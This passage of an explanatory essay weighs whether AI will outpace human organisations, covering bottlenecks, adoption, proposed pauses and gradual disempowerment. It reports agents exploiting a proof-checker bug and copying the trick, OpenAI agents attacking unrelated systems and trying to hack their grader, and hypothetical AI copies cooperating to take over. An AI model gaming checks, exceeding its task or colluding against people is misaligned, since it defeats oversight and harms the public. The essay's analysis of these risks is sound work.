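Other tasks lack headroom because they soon become too hard for anyone. Weather is chaotic, meaning that small errors in measuring today's conditions grow into large errors in the forecast. If those errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. The work required for some calculations also grows rapidly with the size of the problem. If a delivery company can check every possible order for visiting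 20 addresses, a computer a thousand times faster could do the same for 22 addresses in the same time, but not for 23.

Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often matter little in practice. No computer will ever search every possible game of chess, but programs play superbly by searching a tiny fraction of them. Delivery companies can quickly find a route that is nearly the shortest. A mathematical limit holds AI back only if good approximations are also hard to find, and theorists know little about which important problems are hard to approximate.

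In contests, each side's gains can cancel the other's. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. But the gains cancel only if both sides have them, so a defendant whose lawyer worked without AI could be in serious trouble.

AI can pull much further ahead when progress depends mainly on thinking time, or when people use inefficient methods. People are slow at arithmetic, for example, because they can keep only a few digits in mind. In 2022 Grace described a possible future in which science becomes extremely fast in fields where thinking had been the main bottleneck, but not in medicine. Mathematics has since looked like one of those fast fields. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when it upgraded one of the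 models. According to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another in a single chat thread.

When people already perform close to the maximum possible, AI's lead is permanently limited. If doctors with good tools diagnose 95% of cases correctly, AI can never beat them by more than five percentage points. Those five points may still matter a great deal, since a system that reduced errors from 5% to 0.1% would make one-fiftieth as many mistakes.

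### The work that nobody can speed up

A project can also have plenty of headroom and still contain steps that take a fixed time. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s times as long as before. The total speed-up is therefore

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. Computer scientists originally used the law to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Making half of a project 100 times faster only about doubles the speed of the whole. Making 90% of it 100 times faster makes the whole about 9 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the whole would be only 10 times faster.

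*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design, with illustrative figures. If engineers spend 20% of their time writing a design and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster. A dramatic improvement at one step may therefore barely change when a product is ready.

A drug trial might take three years, with one year of planning, paperwork and analysis and two years of waiting to see which patients recover. If AI does that one year of work 100 times faster, the trial still takes just over two years. A company without AI has the same two-year wait, so AI can never finish this trial more than 1.5 times as fast as the company does.

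AI could save more time by changing the trial itself. If it found a blood test that predicted after six months who would recover, the trial would take about six months, nearly six times faster. Researchers would first need evidence that the test was reliable, which might take years. AI could also help a company run many trials at once, though the number of willing patients would then become the limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which can take on more routine work in the same time even when they cannot finish a given project sooner.

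AI can speed up more of the work in a software project. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the formula to projects in which each stage speeds up by a different amount. The extended formula divides each stage's share of the time by that stage's speed-up, adds the results and divides 1 by the total. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Days without AI | Speed-up | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
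| Writing code | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Testing | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Agreeing what the customer wants | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Security approval | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Whole project | 100 | 4 | 25 |

If AI sped up only the coding, the project would take 62 days. With AI helping at other stages too, it takes 25 days, most of them spent on people's discussions and approvals. An AI system that could work out what the customer wants from old emails, and needed nobody's approval, might finish in about a week. Bottlenecks can therefore increase AI's lead as well as reduce it, since everyone has to wait for patients but only those who must consult a committee have to wait for one.

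*The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes that only people can handle the new parts of a job. If 5% of a project is new in this sense, no number of agents can make it more than 20 times faster. But that share may shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which some tasks still need people. With unlimited computing power, research capacity could not exceed

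L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for any shortfall on another, and AI that does 90% of the tasks makes the researchers at most 10 times as productive. At 99%, the limit is 100 times. If σ is 0.5, these limits rise to 100 times and 10,000 times.

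In this model, research keeps accelerating only if AI becomes more efficient and the set of tasks it can do grows fast enough. Greater efficiency provides the growing number of AI researchers that research needs, but if the set of tasks grows too slowly, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. This bottleneck exists only while some of the work requires people.

### Experiments, money and ideas

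Genewein and colleagues list several limits that could slow AI's progress beyond the human level, and give reasons why each might not. They don't settle which limits will be serious.

**Experiments.** AI systems doing research would still have to wait for experimental results, even if they thought much faster than people. Chemical reactions take time, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough to skip the laboratory. Better chips also require factories, which take time to build. Genewein and colleagues reply that more capable AI may choose better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments. The results on choosing AI experiments support this, since Claude needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert. Waiting would then reduce AI's lead but not eliminate it. If each experiment takes a month and AI needs five where people need ten, AI finishes in half the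 time, however quickly either side thinks.

**Resources.** Larger AI systems need more money, electricity, chips and data-centre sites. Adding chips also helps less and less if they spend most of their time moving data between one another. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI may earn enough to pay for its own expansion, and that research can make it more efficient. If spending on hardware stopped growing but computing costs kept falling at the rate they estimate, the same budget would buy about a million times as much AI work after ten years. Growing investment would bring far more, but an organisation improving by 5% a year would become only 1.6 times as capable over the same decade.

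Text is also scarce, because people write new material more slowly than developers enlarge their models. Models can generate their own training data, but repeatedly training on unfiltered output can make them worse. The method works better when a system can check which of its attempts succeeded, as a chess program can when it plays against itself.

Research productivity tends to fall as a field matures, and this may also be true of AI research. Genewein and colleagues reply that it is much easier to add AI researchers than human ones. The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the number of AI researchers could rise 18-fold in about 15 months at the same cost. That would meet the need for more thinking, but the added researchers would also have more experiments to run.

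**New concepts.** AI learns mostly from human writing, so it may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would derive general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation.

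The example is weaker evidence against AI than it first seems, because no scientist of 1600 could have worked out general relativity either. It took a whole community three centuries of experiments and mathematics, so the fair comparison is with a community of AI systems that could run experiments for as long as they needed. Genewein and colleagues say that groups of AI systems might go far beyond the human level even if each member did not, and that learning from direct interaction with the world might remove the barrier altogether. If the barrier remained, AI would still be faster than people and have a better memory, but it would depend on people for its most original ideas.

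**Tests above the human level.** Developers improve AI by measuring its performance, which is hard when nobody can do the task well enough to judge the answer. AI may also learn to pass the test without doing the task. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

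AI could help by writing new tests, or by looking for cheating, as some of those agents did. Developers could also judge AI by whether it advances science, which is harder to fake but gives slow and noisy feedback. Human organisations have a similar difficulty judging experts who know more than their managers. It may be worse for AI, because training can lead an AI to exploit a flaw in a test far more thoroughly than an employee would.

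### How quickly can people adopt AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the underlying methods improve. Companies first have to turn a method into a useful product, and people then have to change how they work. Factories got little benefit from electric motors until owners rearranged their factories around production lines, nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station.

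Safety concerns slow adoption further. One widely used system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions depended partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and so on diagnoses doctors had already made. Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers spent over two decades on self-driving cars because they could not let the cars crash millions of times.

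Narayanan and Kapoor see possible limits on AI methods too. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas. For decades, most of them neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI.

The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace, rather than the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy and install anything. It expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and notes that little regulation stops an AI company from using its own models. It also argues that because some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, the decades needed to develop self-driving cars point to a weakness in how current AI learns, which better AI might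 not have.

Evidence from 2026 supports the AI Futures Project's view of AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the company's research. The Free Press Journal reports that AI has also contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, though OpenAI attributes its faster progress mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. Software developers have adopted AI too, and many refused to work without it even for METR's experiment.

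Adoption has been fast in science as well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that Americans used generative AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024. Scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' 2026 survey reported time savings from AI equal to about a sixth of a 40-hour week. The two figures measure different things in different groups, so they can't show how much adoption has grown. Many of the scientists also said that their main bottleneck had moved to experiments and data collection, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. AI has spread quickly among people who work at computers, but there is much less evidence that it has reorganised laboratories or factories.

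Slow adoption is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's other main claim, that people will keep up with AI by using it as a tool. If organisations take decades to learn to use each new system, people with tools will fall further behind what the newest AI can do, unless AI also needs those organisations to get anything done. A drug company's AI does need them, because it cannot recruit patients by itself, but AI that improves its own software in a data centre needs them much less.

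### Could people decide to slow down?

People could also choose not to build more capable AI. Engineers have known how to build supersonic airliners since the 1960s, but no airline flies one today. Superintelligence might likewise be feasible but not inevitable. However, airlines gave up supersonic flight because it was expensive, whereas AI companies expect to make enormous profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. He insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but doubts that companies racing for such a market should regulate themselves.

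In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He called for this partly because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and that democracies agree on limits and then seek agreement with other countries. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support.

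*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Mills does not say what share of employees agree. Anthropic says it delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, and Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training some systems and postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

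Holding back a release limits AI progress much less than stopping development does. If a company keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one, AI continues to improve while everyone outside the company works with older tools. That could increase AI's lead over most human organisations.

In November, Pachocki proposed limiting development itself by having companies agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they can monitor them better. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of text. Developers usually report its logarithm, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave the actual next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, a typical probability of 37%. Pachocki expects unpredictable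 new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

One difficulty, which Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a score of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each 50%, for a score of 0.69 per token. Both models predict the word equally well, since 0.5 × 0.5 is also 25%. Measuring perplexity per word or per character would avoid this problem. A bigger weakness is that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

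Governments have so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

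In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive improvement, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that this is an objection to a unilateral pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The blogger also complains that companies, to protect their trade secrets, have not given outside evaluators the employee-like access they promised.

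A global pause would need the United States and China to agree. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, which gave Beijing reason to be suspicious. Genewein and colleagues warn that military and economic rivalry could override attempts to slow down, because countries that adopt powerful technologies tend to gain influence over those that don't.

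The two governments have nonetheless started to talk. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds. Genewein and colleagues think a large, visible accident could make further development politically impossible even if it remained technically feasible.

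A temporary pause would mostly delay AI's lead. Suppose all developers stopped improving AI for two years while an organisation kept improving by 5% a year. The organisation would end up about 10% more capable. If AI's capacity then grew tenfold a year again, AI would make up the difference in roughly two weeks. The pause would be valuable mainly for what people did during it, such as learning to monitor AI better. A lasting limit would have a much larger effect, because people could keep improving their tools and organisations while AI stayed where it was.

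## If organisations absorb AI, does that protect people?

An AI system whose goals conflict with people's is more dangerous the further ahead it is of everyone who might oppose it. Its lead may be much smaller over organisations that use AI themselves than over a lone person. Someone who considers only the lead over a lone person may therefore expect people to lose control suddenly.

Grace argues that a small lead would leave people with cheap remedies, such as subsidising human work or putting AI at an economic disadvantage. Suppose AI agents do a job for $100 and people with tools do it equally well for $105. A 5% tax on the agents' work would remove their advantage. If the people charged $1,000, the tax would have to be 900%.

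Some employers might pay the extra $5 without a tax. Grace points out that nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure of their values, so an employer may prefer slightly worse staff whom it has more reason to trust. She also doubts that intelligence is enough to win power, because money, allies and social standing matter too. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, has little power, for example. And as long as companies own AI systems, the companies collect what the systems earn. But an employer who would pay $5 more for staff it can trust probably wouldn't pay $900 more.

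### Does long-term planning favour AI?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science. But both companies would have those abilities, so the all-AI company would win easily only if AI were also much better at strategy.

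Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that can carry a given load, from long-term goals, such as raising a country's income over a generation. Other people can judge a bridge design when they receive it, but nobody can judge a national strategy until long after it starts. An AI system that set out to take over the world would need long-term goals. They argue that people would lose control only if such systems were far more useful than AI with short-term goals in several important fields. Otherwise people could use short-term AI to defend themselves, for example by having it write software that is much harder to hack.

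Barak and Edelman are optimistic mainly because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Complex weather models beat simple ones over days but not over months, and Barak and Edelman expect the same of strategy. As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

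The Swedish figures are weak evidence about AI. Boards and voters choose leaders partly for their ambition and connections, so the scores don't show how much a cleverer leader would achieve. Chief executives of the smallest companies in the data scored only 0.4, less than half as far above average as those who ran the largest. Small advantages in strategy can also add up. If two companies start at the same size and one grows 5% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be twice as large after 36 years.

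Barak and Edelman also think that long-term goals are hard to learn by trial and error. If every step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only one in 23,000 survives 1,000. Developers have since found ways around part of this problem. For example, the agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler had hundreds of tests to pass along the way, so they could tell whether they were succeeding before they finished. A plan to dominate an industry over twenty years offers far fewer tests.

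An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a human executive could check whether the share rose. An AI chief executive might follow a plan like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which makes sense only after working through a vast number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans often pay off in a chaotic world, and expect boards to reject them. If they are wrong, companies that insist on an explanation will lose to companies that trust AI blindly. A reader commented on their essay that AI would need only one such plan to work.

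### What if AI systems outnumber people?

Even AI that plans no better than people could be dangerous in large numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that its maker could use the computing power used for training to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the number of people Google employs, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

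Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that these systems work together against humanity. He doubts that people could reliably stop them by switching off servers. He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could dominate the rest. He replies that if AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another, their total number and resources compared with people's matter, not how many owners they have.

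Both sides can therefore agree that no single AI system would be far cleverer than an organisation, and still disagree about the danger. Grace says that how much AI work would go towards seizing power is an empirical question. In one future she describes, most of it goes towards the tasks people set, and the rest is too little to take power quickly. If 1% of 300 million copies turned hostile, 297 million would still work for people, but if every copy had the same flaw, people would lose the help of all 300 million at once. Copies of one model do share weaknesses, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes, though giving the same wrong answer in a test is very different from turning against people together.

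Karnofsky's argument also shows that it is risky to count AI tools as part of the human side. Suppose a company's people do 5% of its problem-solving and its AI does 95%. The company may keep up with every rival, but in a conflict with AI it can rely on the 95% only if its own systems remain loyal.

### Corporations as a precedent

People already live with powerful organisations whose goals differ from theirs. Grace argues that the standard argument for AI catastrophe proves too much, because it also applies to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. The argument would therefore imply that corporations will destroy humanity or gradually take control of the future, yet most people think they cause real but manageable problems.

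A more worried observer could reply that some corporations are already unfriendly, since they seek money and computing power for purposes that may harm the public. Governments also challenge Grace's argument more than companies do. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any corporation, and governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. Companies may have a better record partly because governments don't let them own such weapons. But no government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted for ever.

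Corporations and governments also depend on people. A company that wants to dump poison in a river needs employees to do it, and they can refuse, resign or tell a newspaper. Grace accepts that corporations may be safer than AI because they consist of people, but says the case for AI risk then has to rely on that difference. It shrinks when a company replaces its employees with AI. Developers can train AI to refuse harmful orders, but the company's conduct then depends on a few developers' choices instead of thousands of employees' consciences. The good record of companies staffed by people is therefore poor evidence of how AI-staffed companies would behave.

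### How people could lose control of a company that keeps up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because companies and governments need their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages and bargaining power, and companies have less reason to provide what they want. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or suddenly becoming much more capable.

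David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, makes a similar point about politics. Robert Wiblin summarises his view as being that liberal democracy is a historical aberration, which arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

The same process could happen inside a single company. Suppose a freight company's AI makes 10,000 routing and pricing decisions a day, and an employee needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. A rival that checks one decision in a hundred needs one person for less than half a day. If the AI is usually right, the rival can charge less and answer customers sooner, and the first company has to copy it or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar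 pressure to make companies hand investment and strategy over to AI.

The company then has little reason to train new pricing staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in such skills even before AI can do the job, because few people will spend years learning a trade that is about to disappear. Losing those skills makes delegating to AI look even wiser. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer overturns 2% of its correct decisions. A reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors raises accuracy by about one percentage point, but one who corrects only 20% lowers it by about one point, so the managers would be right to stop the reviews.

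By ordinary standards this company has kept up with AI. It makes a profit and has human directors, but they approve decisions that nobody on the staff can judge. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, without presenting data, that whole countries will end up in a similar position, in which people still vote and hold office but lack the expertise to challenge what AI decides.

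Some evidence supports the individual steps. Many software developers refused to work without AI even for an experiment, and people who programmed with AI agents understood the code less well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own. These examples show dependence and competition, but they don't show that people have already lost control of any company.

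Armed forces may feel the strongest pressure to delegate, because an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that military operations may become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully as AI takes over more of them. Leaders may also leave decisions to a machine if they have only minutes to make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 happening ten times faster. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

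### Would the owners lose control too?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, doubts that everyone would lose power. It argues that if wages disappear, income will go to whoever owns the companies and computers, and that those owners will be people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. People would also still decide which films, books and ideas to pay for. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers whether their policies were about to make them lose control.

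This reply assumes that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what people want. Misaligned advisers might mislead their owners. If AI is aligned, the post predicts that a few people will end up with most of the power. Its guess is that either this outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AI. That is little comfort to most people, because a warehouse worker with no shares or bargaining power loses control whether a few people keep it or nobody does.

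People could also grow richer while losing influence. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold and people's share of income falls from 100% to 5%. They would have five times as much income as before, but AI systems would direct nearly all economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people struggle to meet their basic needs. If AI companies competed for land and energy until the price of necessities rose tenfold, people could afford only half as much of them as before, even with five times the income.

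Gradual change also gives people time to respond. The Alignment Forum post argues that people will understand the problem better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help solve it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The freight company could still recover by hiring experienced staff from elsewhere, as long as such staff exist and the company can stay in business while working more slowly than its rivals.

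Voters could support a law requiring every freight company to keep trained staff. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses giving AI agents a legal status like that of corporations, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion before voters act. If one country passed such a law, business might also move to countries without one.

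Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in society may organise, and politicians may take up their cause. Jedlička therefore expects reversals, differences between countries and perhaps serious conflict, possibly before AI is capable enough to justify the fear. This makes it less likely that people will gradually lose power without resisting, though a violent conflict over AI could also be a disaster.

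The Alignment Forum post also tries to construct the strongest version of Kulveit and colleagues' case. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies sell more AI like that, and people adopt beliefs that justify using it. Cautious people start fewer AI companies and gradually own less of the economy. The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which the post calls unstable because AI good enough to help with alignment might fix the problem, while badly misaligned AI might sabotage the work. Still, its author found the scenario more convincing than expected.

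### Should people hand decisions over?

Handing decisions to AI is not necessarily a loss. The Alignment Forum post argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so keeping control from well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. An airline passenger doesn't control the plane but still gets to the city she chose. She relies on being able to switch airlines next time, and on regulators who can ground an unsafe one.

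On 25 November 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints Axios's follow-up, adds that a company slide from several years ago described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei, the company's chief executive, had repeatedly advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

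Other executives had already spoken against handing over control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for "all agency and control and voice in the future".

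Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that efficiency and security are never worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea", even if AI governed better, and said the case against autocracy applied word for word to AI rule. He distinguished governing from specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often clearly desirable. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

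The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not address some of his earlier remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to people and other AI systems. The February remark could fit his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. The 2024 remark is harder to reconcile with it, though people can predict things they don't want. Ya Libnan notes that he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

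In public, all three executives reject letting AI run society. It is less clear whether Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks will last. Deciding whether to approve one mortgage is a task, but if every bank leaves that task to AI, AI also largely decides which neighbourhoods get new houses and which decline, though no government gave it that power. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and that each new Claude model speeds up development of the next. Amodei acknowledges that "we may want limits" on this process, but has not said where they should be.

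### Strengthening the human side

Some proposals would use AI to help people make better collective decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests AI tools that check claims during a debate, forecast the effects of policies and teach politicians about important issues. It also proposes that governments change their rules so that civil servants who handle sensitive information can use the best models. According to the paper, many of them in the United States and Britain can't easily use these models now, although the public can.

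MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if governments wait for aligned superintelligence to solve these problems, it would come too late in some cases. A group might use less advanced AI to seize power first, and new treaties and institutions take years to set up. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future wealth to a 20% chance of all of it.

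The report doesn't describe trials of these tools, but in tests elsewhere, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as teams of professionals. A government can therefore buy good forecasts cheaply. But it may ignore them, since officials often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology and might treat AI advice the same way.

Evans and colleagues propose institutions in which AI systems check one another. For example, a labour ministry's AI could examine whether a company's hiring software discriminates, and a court's AI could review another government department's risk assessments. They compare this with a courtroom, which works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them.

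They don't report a trial of such an institution, and the closest evidence is mixed. In the research community of nearly a thousand AI agents, AI reviewers reran experiments and agents withdrew mistaken claims. But when one agent found a way to cheat in the experiment on mathematical proofs, others copied it, though some objected. Checks work much better if they are independent. If two auditors each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of violations get past both. If they have the same blind spots, as many as 10% may. Auditors from two different companies might share blind spots, so buying from both might help less than a government expects.

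*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of weapons, because even officers it doesn't trust can show compassion or disobey an order. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded his captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo after the captain had wrongly concluded that war had begun. An agreement to keep people in control would also reduce the pressure on each side to delegate more to machines than its rival does. But compliance would be much harder to verify than a missile count, because inspectors would have to tell whether an officer still makes the decision or only confirms what a machine has chosen.
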